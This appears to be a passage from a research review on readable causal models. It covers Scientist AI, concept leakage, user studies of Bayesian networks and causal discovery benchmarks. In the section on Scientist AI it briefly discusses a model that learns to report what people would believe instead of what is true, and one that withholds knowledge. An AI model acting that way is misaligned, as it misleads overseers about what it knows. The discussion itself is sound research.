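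However, the Predictor contains no explicit graph that a person could inspect. Bengio and colleagues use causal models to define the ideal answers, and the Predictor is a neural network trained to approximate them. It would compute the three probabilities in the X-ray example from its weights, so a radiologist who disagreed with the 20% would have to add measurements and have the network retrained. The graph that the Explainer proposes applies only to one question, as an attribution graph applies only to one prompt.

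The Predictor's answers may also contradict each other, which can't happen in a Bayesian network with exact inference. If it gave 40% when asked directly about the smoker's X-ray, that would conflict with the 22.2%. Training penalises such conflicts, but Bengio and colleagues expect that the Predictor will never be perfectly consistent in practice. Scientist AI is an opaque learner that people could question much like a graphical model.

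The approach is also still a proposal. The 2026 paper states what sorting the data must achieve but gives no finished algorithm for it, and its main results are mathematical arguments. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the safety case as resting on assumptions and proposes experiments to test them.

### When a concept carries extra information

All these designs rely on named quantities at the boundary between the neural part and the readable part. One objection is that these quantities can carry information their names do not cover, a problem researchers call concept leakage.

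Suppose a hospital connects an image-recognition network to the lung cancer model. The network estimates the probability that an X-ray shows formations. The model gives a 5.0% chance of cancer if the X-ray shows formations and 0.15% if it doesn't. The hospital trains the whole system on final diagnoses only. For its sickest patients, who have cancer more often, it uses a portable scanner whose images look slightly different.

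Training can then raise the network's output for every image from the portable scanner. The network might give 0.60 for a patient imaged on the ordinary scanner and 0.95 for one imaged on the portable scanner, even though their formations are equally clear. The model would then report risks of 3.1% and 4.8%. Nothing in the graph refers to scanners, so a doctor would assume the second image showed clearer formations.

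One remedy is to have radiologists label the formations and train the network on their labels. Pojer and colleagues proved that if the training data include the label a neural network is meant to predict, the network's best weights are the same whether it is trained alone or as part of the whole model. The diagnoses then don't affect what the network's output means. But if formations are more common in the portable scanner's images, the network may still use the scanner as a clue.

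Another remedy is to round the output to yes or no, so that it can carry very little extra information. Rounding also discards the network's uncertainty about blurred images, and it works less well with many concepts, since 20 yes-or-no answers have over a million combinations. The same limit applies to Scientist AI, where each latent statement is either true or false but an explanation may contain many of them. The hospital can at least test for leakage by checking whether the network's output depends on the scanner when radiologists judge the images to be equivalent.

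### When a name means something else

A network can also learn the wrong meaning altogether, and less varied evidence leaves more room for this. Suppose someone trains the digit program only on whether each total is odd or even. A network that misreads every digit as the next one up, and 9 as 0, would still get every answer right, because switching both digits between odd and even doesn't change whether their total is odd or even. Training on exact totals prevents this, since the program would add two 2s and get 6.

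Bengio and colleagues make a similar argument, which they call semantic anchoring, for Scientist AI. The meaning of a sentence such as "this remedy works" has to fit measurements, translations, paraphrases, contradictions and claims from many sources. A hidden meaning that differed from the ordinary one would fit some of this evidence badly or need a longer description to fit it all.

A wrong meaning is hard to rule out when it fits nearly all the evidence. For example, "the remedy works" could come to mean "people who saw the evidence would believe that the remedy works". This is the human simulator from the problem of the diamond in the vault. Scientist AI partly addresses it by using separate sentences for what is true and what people say. The training data would also contain many cases in which later measurements proved people's beliefs wrong, and these favour the ordinary meaning. For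 mistakes that nobody has ever discovered, the design depends on the Predictor generalising correctly from the mistakes that were discovered.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that they have not fully solved this problem, since the network may contain knowledge it cannot express in sentences. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, in its summary of a talk by Bengio, makes the more limited claim that such a system may withhold knowledge but won't lie. That claim still assumes that the sentences mean what they appear to mean. The 2026 paper suggests checking this with paraphrases, translations and pairs of contradictory statements, which would expose a meaning that changes between contexts. A meaning that was wrong in the same way everywhere, like the digits that were all one too high, could pass these checks, so someone would also have to compare the answers with measurements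 the Predictor was never trained on.

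## Do people understand and reason better with these models?

A doctor can misread a network even if every variable means what its name suggests. In studies, most newcomers can read a small network after a short lesson. They like explanations of a network's reasoning, though few experiments have checked whether these help. The clearest benefit so far is for people who build a network themselves with software. They answer probability problems much better than people without the software.

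### Reading a small network

In the study by Babakov and colleagues, 124 people from an online research panel read a short introduction based on the ASIA network and watched a video of a network's probabilities changing as evidence came in. Most knew little about Bayesian networks, though all had finished at least a technical or community college and many worked in finance or computing. They then took a quiz with five multiple-choice questions, some of them about the lung cancer network:

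| Topic of the question | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The purpose of the study | 96% |
| What a Bayesian network helps to model | 98% |
| Which option is an example of a node | 65% |
| Which causal statement matches the graph | 84% |
| Whether an abnormal X-ray could affect other variables | 85% |

These figures leave out three people who gave meaningless responses or used AI to write their answers. The first two questions mainly checked that people were paying attention. The question about nodes was the hardest. The right answer was "Patient lives in a polluted area", but 22 people chose "The probability that a patient has lung cancer", which confuses a variable with its probability. Another 16 chose an arrow.

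On the last question, 15 people thought the X-ray result could not affect anything else because no arrows lead out of it. Someone who reasoned this way would think an X-ray can't provide evidence of cancer. The 85% who got it right may not all have understood the principle, because the correct option restated what the introduction had just taught them. The lesson and the quiz also left out explaining away, which Babakov and colleagues thought might be too difficult for the general public.

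Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026) asked harder questions. They showed 240 adults in China causal graphs about private tutoring and interest rates. Half also read a text that listed the relationships directly, and the other half read a story containing the same facts. Some questions asked which variables to hold fixed when measuring an effect. Suppose tutoring reduces pupils' sleep, and lack of sleep lowers their test scores. To measure the total effect of tutoring, one should not hold sleep fixed, because comparing only pupils who sleep equally long leaves out the part of the effect that works through sleep.

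People who read the direct text answered 87.9% of the questions correctly, and people who read the story answered 91.5% correctly. The difference was not statistically significant in the main test (p = 0.57), but it was in a second analysis (p = 0.04). About 77% of participants got all six questions right, so there was little room for either text to do better. These are good results, but participants already had to know what "controlling for a variable" means. Everyone also had both a graph and a text, so we can't tell from this experiment how much the graph contributed.

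Deng and colleagues then watched 24 other people, who had little or no training in causal inference, use a graph and both texts however they liked. All 24 relied on the graph or its numbers to work out what was connected to what, but 20 used the direct text to check details. One said, "I don't know whether this arrow has a positive or negative effect." The arrow from Smoker to Cancer would look the same if smoking prevented cancer. Seventeen mentioned difficulties such as several paths with opposing effects, and one wanted to know how A would affect B if everything else stayed the same, which inference software can compute but the drawing doesn't show.

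### Mistakes in causal reasoning

Psychologists have found that people often misjudge whether one thing is relevant to another, a judgment Pearl thought they could make easily. In particular, people tend to see dependences that a causal graph rules out.

The independence rule that people break is called the Markov condition, and it holds in every Bayesian network. *Models of Variability in Probabilistic Causal Judgments* uses a simple test of it, a network with one cause and two effects. When the cause is present, each effect has an 80% probability, whether the other effect is present, absent or unknown. People tend to give a higher figure when the other effect is present. In the lung cancer network, the same mistake would be to think that a cancer patient with a positive X-ray is more likely to be short of breath than one with a negative X-ray.

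In *Probabilistic causal reasoning under time pressure*, participants estimated probabilities in three-variable networks under different deadlines. Their estimates depended strongly on a variable that should have made no difference. The deadline did not significantly affect the size of this error, so haste alone probably doesn't explain it.

*Beyond Markov* compares two possible explanations. One is that information leaks through a variable that ought to block it. The other, which fitted the participants' answers better, is that people favour situations in which everything is present or everything is absent. The lung cancer tables can be used to show how such a preference would produce the error. In these tables, 58.5% of cancer patients have both a positive X-ray and dyspnoea, and 31.5% have a positive X-ray only. Someone who gave the first group twice its proper weight would put a cancer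 patient's probability of dyspnoea at 117 / (117 + 31.5), or 79%, after a positive X-ray, but still at 65% after a negative one. The correct answer is 65% in both cases.

*A Magic Act in Causal Reasoning* (Rehder, 2025) uses a model called the mutation sampler to predict when people will make such errors. In this model, people make systematic mistakes when they lack the mental resources to reason correctly. Researchers had already used the model to predict conditions that would reverse the error, and Rehder used it to predict others that would eliminate it. If the model is right, people have roughly the right idea of causation but can't do all the reasoning in their heads, so software should help them. The deadline result fits this account less well, since one would expect people with less time to make bigger errors.

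Some of these "errors" may be reasonable. A lung specialist might know that large tumours are easier to see on an X-ray and more likely to cause breathlessness. The specialist would then be right to infer that a cancer patient with a positive X-ray is more likely to be breathless. The graph misses this link because it has no variable for tumour size, so an experimenter who assumed the graph was correct would mark the specialist wrong.

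### Explaining away in practice

People also explain away less than they should. Cruz, Hahn and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Away, Augmentation, and the Assumption of Independence*, tested this with a story about an island where three kinds of mosquito spread a fever. For each kind, a person has a 70% chance of being bitten by an infected mosquito in a given month. A bite from a Reb mosquito transmits the fever 90% of the time, a bite from a Mar mosquito 50%, and a bite from a Murb mosquito 10%.

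If someone has the fever, the probability of a Reb bite is 84.7%. If we then learn that a Mar mosquito bit them, it falls to 80.6%, because the Mar bite is another possible source of the fever. If we learn that no Mar mosquito bit them, it rises to 96.8%. Participants only had to say whether the probability would go up, go down or stay the same. Here are the answers of the 37 people in the final sample, averaged over questions about Reb and Mar bites:

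| New information about a patient with fever | Correct answer | Average size of the change | Chose the correct answer | Chose "the same" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The other mosquito bit them | Lower | 4 points | 35% | 57% |
| The other mosquito did not bite them | Higher | 16 points | 66% | 32% |

Guessing would give 33%, so people did no better than chance at explaining away. Cruz and colleagues suspect that the size of the change matters more than its direction, because participants also did badly on another kind of question where the correct change was just as small. If they're right, people should do better on the lung cancer network, where learning about high pollution lowers the probability of smoking by 31 points. But the experiment didn't test explaining away with a change that large, and earlier studies found that people often adjust too little.

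Most experiments describe the causal structure to participants in words. *Do Markov Violations and Failures of Explaining Away Persist with Experience?* points out that researchers had rarely tested people who learned it from individual cases, a way of learning that should encourage accurate reasoning. Rehder and Waldmann compared the two approaches in 2017 and found larger errors when people read a description of the causal model than when they saw data. A doctor who looks at a graph is in much the same position as the people who read a description. Showing the doctor some example patients as well might therefore help, though this needs testing with real networks.

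These mistakes make it risky to rely on people's intuitions about a graph and more useful to let a computer do the calculations, because people most often misjudge the independences the graph encodes.

### Whether explanations help

An explanation could correct such mistakes, but most studies ask people how much they like it and don't test what they learned from it. Sevilla and colleagues asked 25 computer scientists and engineers to compare three ways of presenting the ASIA network's reasoning, and dropped four who had misunderstood the task or rushed through it. Participants rated on a scale from 1 to 5 whether each version helped them understand how and why the probabilities changed:

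| Version | Average rating |
|---|---|
| A plain statement of the change, with pictures of the network before and after | 3.24 |
| Kyrimi and colleagues' three-level explanation | 3.15 |
| Factor arguments | 4.10 |

The three-level explanation did no better than a statement that gave no reasons. Some participants couldn't see why it ignored certain findings, or what it meant for a finding "not to support" a change. Factor arguments received 27 of 41 votes for the version that best helped people understand. Some participants found them too detailed, while others found the detail useful.

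One of the survey's examples shows why ratings are not enough. A patient has an abnormal X-ray and no breathlessness, and these findings together raise the probability that the patient does not have bronchitis from 55% to 80.7%. If the lack of breathlessness were the only finding, the probability would be 84.7%. The abnormal X-ray lowers it by four percentage points, partly because it suggests another disease that can cause breathlessness, which makes the lack of breathlessness less informative about bronchitis. The factor-argument version combines the two findings into one argument and concludes that bronchitis is "strongly more likely to be" absent, so a reader could easily think that the X-ray is part of the evidence against bronchitis. The survey didn't ask participants what the X-ray contributed, so they could have given this explanation top marks and still misunderstood the X-ray's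 effect.

Babakov and colleagues also used factor arguments in the second part of their study. Each participant saw one version of a case about a car accident. In one version, the car had anti-lock brakes but no airbags, and the driver's medical bills came to about $10,000. These facts raised the probability of severe damage to the car from 12.8% to 55.3%. Most people found the prediction clear and justified without an explanation, but also agreed that they needed one. After reading an explanation, most agreed that it was clear, that it helped them understand, and that it increased their trust.

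Babakov and colleagues describe this as a significant improvement, but the study can't establish that. Participants rated different statements before and after the explanation, there was no control group, and nobody took a second quiz. The ratings also come from only 88 people, after the researchers excluded 25 who scored below four out of five on the first quiz and eight who finished in under 15 minutes. The results therefore underrepresent the people who most needed an explanation.

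The written comments are better evidence that newcomers can think critically about a network. Several people noticed that the text called an effect weak while the picture showed a large jump in probability. The two differed because the text described only a single path, while the picture showed the result of all the evidence together. Others asked, as an insurance expert might well do, where the numbers came from, or why "no damage" was the most likely outcome before the network had any facts about the accident.

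### A test with clinicians

Kyrimi and colleagues ran a more realistic test with the network that predicts coagulopathy in injured patients. Sixteen clinicians assessed ten cases, first on their own and then with the network's prediction. For half the cases, they also received the three-level explanation. Different clinicians got the explanation for different cases, so the researchers could compare answers about the same patient with and without it.

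The explanation made no significant difference to how much the clinicians trusted the prediction (p = 0.82), or to how useful they found it for confirming or revising their own assessment. They also planned the same next steps as they had before seeing the prediction. For patients who had coagulopathy, clinicians who saw the explanation rated the risk higher than those who saw only the prediction (p = 0.048). The explanation had no matching benefit for patients without coagulopathy. Since the researchers ran several tests, one result so close to the usual threshold of 0.05 is weak evidence. With only 16 clinicians, the study could also have missed a modest benefit.

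The clinicians rated about 65% of the explanations as clear, but one called the third level "too wordy" and another wanted colour coding for use "in the heat of battle". In 71% of responses, the explanation included at least half of the findings the clinician considered important. However, the measure had no penalty for extra findings, so a program that listed everything known about the patient would have scored 100%.

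A bigger problem is that the researchers chose only cases where the network was right, so more trust was always justified. A good explanation should also make doctors trust the network less when it is wrong, and this study couldn't test that. Deng and colleagues cite earlier research in which explanations made people rely more on an AI's advice whether or not it was correct. If explanations of Bayesian networks have the same effect, a rise in trust could be a bad sign.

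### Building a network

People who build a network decide which variables depend on which and fill in every probability table, and software then does the calculations. Cruz, Desai and colleagues (2020) tested this approach in *Widening Access to Bayesian Problem Solving* with SoloBARD, a program that guides beginners through choosing variables, drawing arrows, entering probabilities and querying the finished network.

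Over two days, 59 people worked on three difficult problems, with two and a half hours for each. Twenty-nine people used SoloBARD, and the other 30 wrote their answers in a blank document after general training in reasoning with probabilities. The SoloBARD group earned 48% of the marks for the questions explicitly asked, compared with 20% for the other group. When the markers also gave credit for explanations and background, the scores were 48% and 32%.

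These differences are large, but the software may not account for all of them. The SoloBARD group had up to three and a half hours of training, compared with one and a half for the other group. The longer course taught people to look for causes and to estimate probabilities with each cause present and absent, which could help even without the software. A third group that took the longer course but had no software would have separated the two effects. The markers could also see that the groups used different answer templates, although they weren't told which group used which template.

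A larger experiment tested the full program, BARD, which lets people build networks in teams. *Individuals vs. BARD* (Korb et al., 2020) compares the program to a calculator, which helps people combine their numbers correctly but can't check whether the numbers are true. The research agency for US intelligence paid for both experiments to find better ways for analysts to weigh evidence.

Korb and colleagues started with 256 participants, 198 of them in 25 teams. The teams used BARD and a version of the Delphi method, in which members first work alone, then see each other's anonymous answers and revise their own. The other 58 worked alone with ordinary office software. They also learned pen-and-paper methods that could, in principle, solve every problem exactly.

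The teams did much better on all three problems. Korb and colleagues measured the difference in average scores in units of the standard deviation of the people working alone:

| Problem | Main difficulty | Advantage of the BARD teams |
|---|---|---|
| Smoking and Cancer | Introductory exercise | 1.6 |
| Kernel Error | Explaining away | 2.2 |
| Cyberattack | Pieces of evidence that depend on each other | 1.4 |

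Even an advantage of 1 would be large. The marks seem reliable, because the researchers disguised some reports as the other group's and found no sign that this changed the marks. About half the participants in each group dropped out before the end.

But the experiment compares teams that had software with individuals who didn't, and teamwork alone could produce a big advantage. Suppose each person has a 20% chance of solving a problem, and a team always recognises a correct answer that a member finds. A team of five then has a 67% chance of success, even without a Bayesian network. Real teams are less reliable, but the BARD teams had about five active members each and could submit the report they rated highest. Korb and colleagues think it very unlikely that teams with ordinary documents would have matched the BARD teams, but they didn't test any.

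The teams' results also look less remarkable when compared with those of the earlier experiment. The BARD teams earned 41% of the marks, less than the 48% earned by individuals with SoloBARD. Their advantage was larger because the people they competed against earned only 17%, compared with 32% in the earlier experiment. Two of the three problems were the same in both experiments. Korb and colleagues suggest that the earlier participants may have been more able, and they worked in a laboratory with bonuses for good performance. The experiment with individuals is therefore better evidence for the value of the network itself.

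In Korb and colleagues' experiment, the problems supplied the probabilities, so participants didn't have to estimate any. This made it possible to mark answers as right or wrong, but it left out a large part of a real analyst's work. Neither experiment tested whether people reasoned better afterwards without the software. They found that a beginner with a few hours of training can use a network to get better answers, which is still useful to an analyst who can keep the software open.

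### The missing comparison with neural networks

These experiments compared different presentations of a Bayesian network, or a Bayesian network with no model at all. None gave some people a Bayesian network and others an explained neural network for the same task, so a hospital choosing between the two can't use these results to decide which one its doctors will understand better. Deng and colleagues cite research showing that more transparency doesn't necessarily help people detect a model's errors, so we shouldn't assume that the Bayesian network would do better.

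We also know little about large networks. ASIA is small, and Babakov and colleagues showed their participants only a simplified part of the insurance network. Kyrimi and colleagues used a larger, clinical network and found the least benefit from explanations, but their study also differed from the others in its participants, task and strictness of testing. Korb and colleagues expected BARD's advantage to grow when they added variables and dependencies to a problem, but it grew only a little for Kernel Error and not detectably for Cyberattack.

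A fairer test would check whether doctors can find a mistake. Researchers could change the X-ray's false-positive rate in the lung cancer network from 20% to 2%, which would raise the probability of cancer after a positive X-ray from 5% to 35%. One group of doctors would use this network, and a second would use a neural network trained on data containing the same mistake, with the best explanations available. Both groups would see the same patients, and the researchers would count how many doctors in each group rejected the 35% figure and how many could identify its cause. They could then repeat the test with a network of several hundred variables, where doctors would not have time to read every table.

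## Is a graph learned from data knowledge about the world?

Doctors could reject a false-positive rate of 2% because they already know roughly what the figure should be. When a program learns a graph from records that nobody understands yet, there may be no one who can check it this way. People could read the graph correctly and still learn something false. Researchers call estimating a graph from data "structure learning", or "causal discovery" when the arrows are meant to show causes. The data determine only part of the graph, and the rest depends on assumptions.

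### Graphs that fit the same data

At least three graphs can give the probability that a patient in the lung cancer example smokes, has cancer and has a positive X-ray:

| Graph | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Smoker → Cancer → X-ray | 0.30 × 0.032 × 0.90 | 0.0086 |
| X-ray → Cancer → Smoker | 0.208 × 0.0503 × 0.825 | 0.0086 |
| Smoker ← Cancer → X-ray | 0.0116 × 0.825 × 0.90 | 0.0086 |

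In the second graph, positive X-rays cause cancer and cancer makes people smoke. This is absurd, but the graph fits any set of records exactly as well as the first one. All three graphs imply that smoking and the X-ray result are independent once the cancer status is known, and they imply no other independence. The collider Smoker → Cancer ← X-ray instead implies that smoking and the X-ray result are independent when the cancer status is unknown. With enough records, a researcher could rule it out, because smokers' X-rays are positive slightly more often.

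*Review of Causal Discovery Methods Based on Graphical Models* (Glymour, Zhang and Spirtes, 2019) calls graphs Markov equivalent if they imply the same independences by d-separation. Equivalent graphs have the same edges, ignoring direction, and the same colliders whose two parents have no edge between them. Independences in observed data can therefore identify an equivalence class of graphs, but cannot distinguish between the graphs within it.

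Some classes have only one member. The full lung cancer network is an example, because Pollution and Smoker form a collider at Cancer, and reversing the arrow from Cancer to X-ray or Dyspnoea would create new colliders. If nobody had recorded pollution, the class would contain four graphs, including one in which the X-ray is the original cause of everything else. Measuring one more variable can therefore make it possible to learn the directions of the other arrows from data.

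### Assumptions and how they fail

Even the equivalence class is only as reliable as the assumptions behind it, and *Causal Learning From Predictive Modeling for Observational Data* lists three. Under the causal Markov assumption, a variable is independent of everything it doesn't affect, given its direct causes. Faithfulness means that the data contain no independences except those the graph implies. Causal sufficiency means that no unrecorded variable is a common cause of two recorded ones.

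Faithfulness fails when two effects cancel. Suppose a gene raises the level of a protein by 2 units but also raises an inhibitor by 1 unit, and each unit of inhibitor lowers the protein by 2. The gene and the protein then look independent, but the inhibitor is still related to both, so a program would output the collider Gene → Inhibitor ← Protein. This graph omits the arrow from the gene to the protein and reverses the one from the inhibitor to the protein. Exact cancellation would be a rare coincidence in most systems, but living cells regulate themselves in ways that hold many quantities steady, and near-cancellation looks the same as exact cancellation in a small dataset.

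Hidden common causes lead to false arrows. Hot weather increases both ice cream sales and drownings. If nobody recorded the temperature, a program that assumes causal sufficiency has to draw an arrow between the two.

Two more variables can reveal the mistake. The price of ice cream affects sales, and the number of lifeguards affects drownings. Price is unrelated to drownings, so sales can't cause drownings, or price would affect them too. Likewise, the number of lifeguards is unrelated to sales, so drownings can't cause sales. The only explanation left is a hidden common cause, which the Fast Causal Inference (FCI) algorithm infers by this reasoning and shows as a two-headed arrow between sales and drownings. But Glymour and colleagues point out that no method based only on independences can distinguish price affecting sales from the two sharing another hidden cause.

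### Searching for a graph

There are 29,281 directed acyclic graphs on five variables and about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ on ten. Scoring all the ten-variable graphs at a billion a second would take about 132 years, so practical methods have to avoid checking them all.

**Independence tests.** The PC algorithm, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, starts with a line between every pair of variables and removes those it can explain away. With unlimited data from the lung cancer network, it would work like this:

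1. Draw all ten lines.
2. Remove the line between any two variables that are independent. This removes Pollution–Smoker.
3. Remove the line between any two variables that are independent given a third. Given Cancer, this removes five more lines, such as Smoker–X-ray. In larger graphs, continue with pairs of variables, then triples.
4. Find colliders. Pollution and Smoker both have a line to Cancer but none to each other, and they were independent without knowing Cancer, so both arrows point to Cancer.
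5. Direct any line that would otherwise create a new collider. The arrows to X-ray and Dyspnoea must point away from Cancer.

With limited data, one wrong test result can cause errors in later steps. Among 1,000 patients, we would expect about 3 cancers in the 100 people exposed to high pollution and 9 in the other 900. If pollution had no effect, chance would still put at least 3 of the 12 cases in the first group about 11% of the time. A test with the usual 5% threshold would therefore remove the line between Pollution and Cancer. That would also remove the collider and the evidence for the direction of every other arrow. Glymour and colleagues note that methods of this kind generally don't provide error probabilities or confidence intervals for the graph. The original algorithm's output could also depend on the order of the tests. According to *Causal discovery in high-dimensional, multicollinear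 datasets*, a later version called PC-stable fixes this by delaying removals until the end of each round.

**Scored search.** Greedy Equivalence Search (GES) starts with a graph that has no arrows. It adds whichever arrow most improves a score, moves to the equivalence class of the resulting graph and repeats. When no addition helps, it removes arrows while that improves the score. A common score is the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards fit and penalises extra parameters, as Murphy's Model Discovery Agent does. Once Smoker is a parent of Cancer, adding Pollution as a second parent requires two more parameters. With 1,000 patients, the new arrow improves the score only if it makes the data more than 1,000 times as likely, and it would typically make them less than 100 times as likely. With 10,000 patients, it would easily improve the score.

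**Continuous optimisation.** Zheng, Aragam and colleagues (2018), in *DAGs with NO TEARS*, replaced the search over separate graphs with a smooth numerical problem. Their method, NOTEARS, works as follows in its linear form:

1. Give every possible arrow a weight, and predict each variable as a weighted sum of the others.
2. Measure the prediction error, and add a penalty for large weights.
3. Add a penalty for cycles, h(W) = trace(exp(W∘W)) − d, where W is the table of weights, W∘W squares each weight and d is the number of variables.
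4. Adjust all the weights together until the cycle penalty is almost zero, then delete arrows with tiny weights.

The cycle penalty is zero exactly when the graph has no cycles. If two variables affect each other with weights a and b, the penalty equals 2cosh(ab) − 2, which is about 1.09 when both weights are 1 and zero when either weight is zero. Because the penalty is smooth, standard optimisation software can minimise it, although it may stop at a solution that isn't the best one.

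### Directions from the shape of the noise

Some methods can choose between equivalent graphs by making stronger assumptions. Suppose one variable is the roll of a die, and another is the total of that die and a second one. If we predict the total from the first die, our uncertainty is the same whatever that die shows, because the second die is still random. If we predict the first die from the total, our uncertainty varies, since a total of 12 means the first die was a 6, while a total of 7 leaves all six numbers equally likely. The constant uncertainty in the first direction suggests that the first die causes the total.

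LiNGAM, a method for linear relationships, uses this kind of asymmetry. It fails when all the variables follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, because both directions then look the same. Glymour and colleagues add that directions are usually hard to recover when variables take only a few values, as in the lung cancer network, unless we know what kind of process produced the data.

Interventions provide better evidence. If researchers lower one gene's activity and another gene responds, the first affects the second. Finding out whether the effect is direct may take more experiments.

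### The protein network of Sachs and colleagues

The standard success story is a 2005 study of human immune cells by Sachs and colleagues. They measured 11 signalling molecules in thousands of individual cells, under nine conditions in which chemicals activated or blocked particular molecules or the whole pathway. According to *On Identifying Significant Edges in Graphical Models of Molecular Networks* (2011), they found the arrows of their Bayesian network with a greedy score-based search that accounted for these interventions. The network contained most of the signalling relationships that biologists already knew.

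Later researchers tested new algorithms against the known relationships, but they didn't all use the same reference graph. *Causal Preference Elicitation* (2026) counts 17 arrows in it, while *Differentiable Cyclic Causal Discovery Under Unmeasured Confounders* (2025) counts 20. The 2025 paper also reports how many changes would turn each method's graph into the reference graph. NOTEARS needed 22 and the best of the four methods listed needed 18, while a graph with no arrows would have needed 20.

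The reference graph may be part of the problem. Cell signalling contains strong feedback loops, which an acyclic graph can't represent. *Linear Causal Discovery with Interventional Constraints* (2025) lists other doubts, including whether the chemicals affected only their intended targets, whether there are hidden common causes, and whether the reference graph agrees with the measurements at all. *Causality-Encoded Diffusion Models for Interventional Sampling and Edge Inference* (2026) tests four disputed links and advises caution about treating the graph as the truth.

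Glymour and colleagues report that reanalyses have generally not recovered either Sachs and colleagues' network or the experts' version. One method that allows feedback came close to an extended expert graph but missed the arrow from Mek to Erk, one of the best-established links in the pathway. A new algorithm that disagrees with the reference graph could therefore be wrong or could have found an error in the graph. The original study is still good evidence that structure learning can work when there are few variables, many measurements and real interventions.

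### Benchmarks that sorting could solve

Simulated data avoid the problem of a doubtful reference graph, because the researcher chooses the true graph. But *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* (Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald, 2021) showed that the variances of simulated variables can reveal their causal order. In a typical simulation, each variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus independent noise, so the variance tends to grow along the arrows. If A is pure noise with a variance of 1, B is A plus independent noise with the same variance, and C is B plus more such noise, the variances are 1, 2 and 3, and sorting the variables by variance recovers the causal order.

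Reisach and colleagues found that simply sorting variables by variance and then fitting regressions could match some continuous optimisation methods on common benchmarks. When they rescaled every variable to the same variance, the optimisation methods no longer found the true graph or even its equivalence class. Rescaling did not change the causal relationships, so a method that had learned them should not have failed.

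In real data, variance depends on the unit. Recording heights in millimetres instead of metres multiplies their variance by a million, which could move height from the start of the apparent causal order to the end. A hospital that ran such a method on its raw records might get arrows that reflect its choice of units. Rescaling the data is a sensible precaution, but Reisach and colleagues warn that simulations of this kind also leave a pattern in the covariances, which a method could use even after rescaling.

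### Tests with real gene experiments

*CausalBench* (Chevalley, Roohani and colleagues, 2022) is a harder test built from experiments on two human cell lines. The experiments used a gene-editing tool to reduce the activity of one gene at a time, for 622 genes in one cell line and 383 in the other. The dataset contains about 163,000 cells from each line. Nobody knows the true graph of gene interactions, so the benchmark compares each proposed arrow with the experiments. If a method draws an arrow from gene A to gene B, the distribution of B's activity should change when A is suppressed. A second measure estimates how many real effects the graph leaves out.

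The classical methods did badly in the published version of the benchmark, *A large-scale benchmark for network inference from single-cell perturbation data* (Chevalley, Roohani and colleagues, 2025). PC, GES and NOTEARS were among the methods that seemed to extract very little information from the data. GIES, a version of GES that uses interventions, did no better than GES. Some methods couldn't handle so many genes at once, so the researchers ran them on small groups of genes and joined the results. This creates hidden common causes wherever a gene in one group affects two in another.

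Methods from a later contest did much better. One of the best, Mean Difference, compares each gene's average activity when another gene is suppressed and when it isn't, which is close to reading the result directly off the experiment. It identifies strong effects but doesn't show whether A affects B directly or through a third gene, as a graph is supposed to. The benchmark's main measures penalise this only lightly, since an indirect effect also changes B's activity.

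*Comparison of interventional causal structure learning algorithms for gene regulatory network inference* (Sprengel and Velten, 2026) tested several of these methods on simulated and real cells. On simulated networks of 10 genes without measurement noise, the two best methods scored at least 0.90 out of 1 on a measure that combines correct and missing arrows. GIES scored 0.76 on these networks, but only 0.30 on networks of 40 genes. Realistic measurement noise reduced the performance of the two best methods the most.

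On real melanoma cells with 221 suppressed genes, the methods disagreed almost completely. Any two of their graphs shared at most 4.8% of the arrows that appeared in either one. At most one of these graphs can be mostly right, and without a reliable reference graph we can't tell which, if any. A biologist who ran only one method would see a readable graph and no sign of this disagreement.

### The newest benchmark

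Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArena*, compared 18 methods on 1,200 simulated systems. Of these, 1,000 have random graphs and unnamed variables, 100 represent processes such as the effect of wildfire smoke on people's health, and 100 follow scientific formulas. The F1 score is twice the number of correct arrows divided by the total number of arrows in the true and proposed graphs. A method that proposed 25 arrows and got 12 right, when the truth had 20, would score 24 / 45, or 0.53. Here are some scores for observational data:

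| Method | Random systems | Everyday processes | Scientific formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression in a random order | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| NOTEARS | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| PC | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| GIES | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| FoundCause | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.52 |

The first method puts the variables in a random order and uses regression to choose each one's parents from those before it. NOTEARS scored no higher than this method, though it proposed far fewer false arrows. On systems with 30 variables, most of the improvement from more data came before 1,000 records, and the best method's score rose only from 0.64 to 0.66 between 1,000 and 10,000.

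That method, FoundCause, is a neural network that had already learned from many artificial systems with known graphs. Its training data were entirely synthetic and included hidden common causes (*FoundCause*, 2026). It may have scored well partly because the test systems resembled its training systems. On 13 real datasets with published graphs, its score fell to 0.21, and another pretrained model led with 0.39. Li and colleagues caution that nobody has independently verified these published graphs, so part of the drop could again come from errors in the graphs used for scoring.

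FoundCause is also opaque. It produces a readable graph, but people can't see why it drew a particular arrow. With PC, they can at least look up which independence test removed a line.

### Asking experts

Experts can supply edge directions that data can't. For example, doctors know that X-rays don't cause smoking. But *Toward a causal model of chronic back pain* warns that expert knowledge is rarely enough to describe all the causal relationships in a field. Its own graph would be too complicated to be useful if it included every plausible cause of back pain.

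Experts also disagree. *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a graph of Alzheimer's disease that five specialists helped to draw. Their individual graphs differed so much that the final version kept any arrow that at least two of them had drawn, even if the other three had left it out. Such a graph is a useful record of what some informed people believe, but it isn't an independent check on whether they are right.

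### Do language models recall graphs or infer them?

Language models can propose arrows faster and more cheaply than a panel of experts. They do well on well-known networks, possibly because those networks were in their training data. Srivastava and colleagues gave language models such as GPT-4 only the name of a published network and asked for its variables and arrows. The answer for the five-variable lung cancer network was perfect. For ASIA, the models supplied every arrow when they were also given the list of variables. On four newer graphs, the models scored zero on the same tests when they were given no part of the graph.

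Other tests found less memorisation. *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026) reports that gpt-5-nano recited ASIA almost perfectly but got only two of 15 arrows right in a second network and none in a third. *DMCD* (2026) found no sign that its language model had memorised the test graphs, and attributes the results to the model's use of the variables' meanings. These findings are compatible because they concern different networks and models. However, text about a graph may still have influenced a model that can't recite it.

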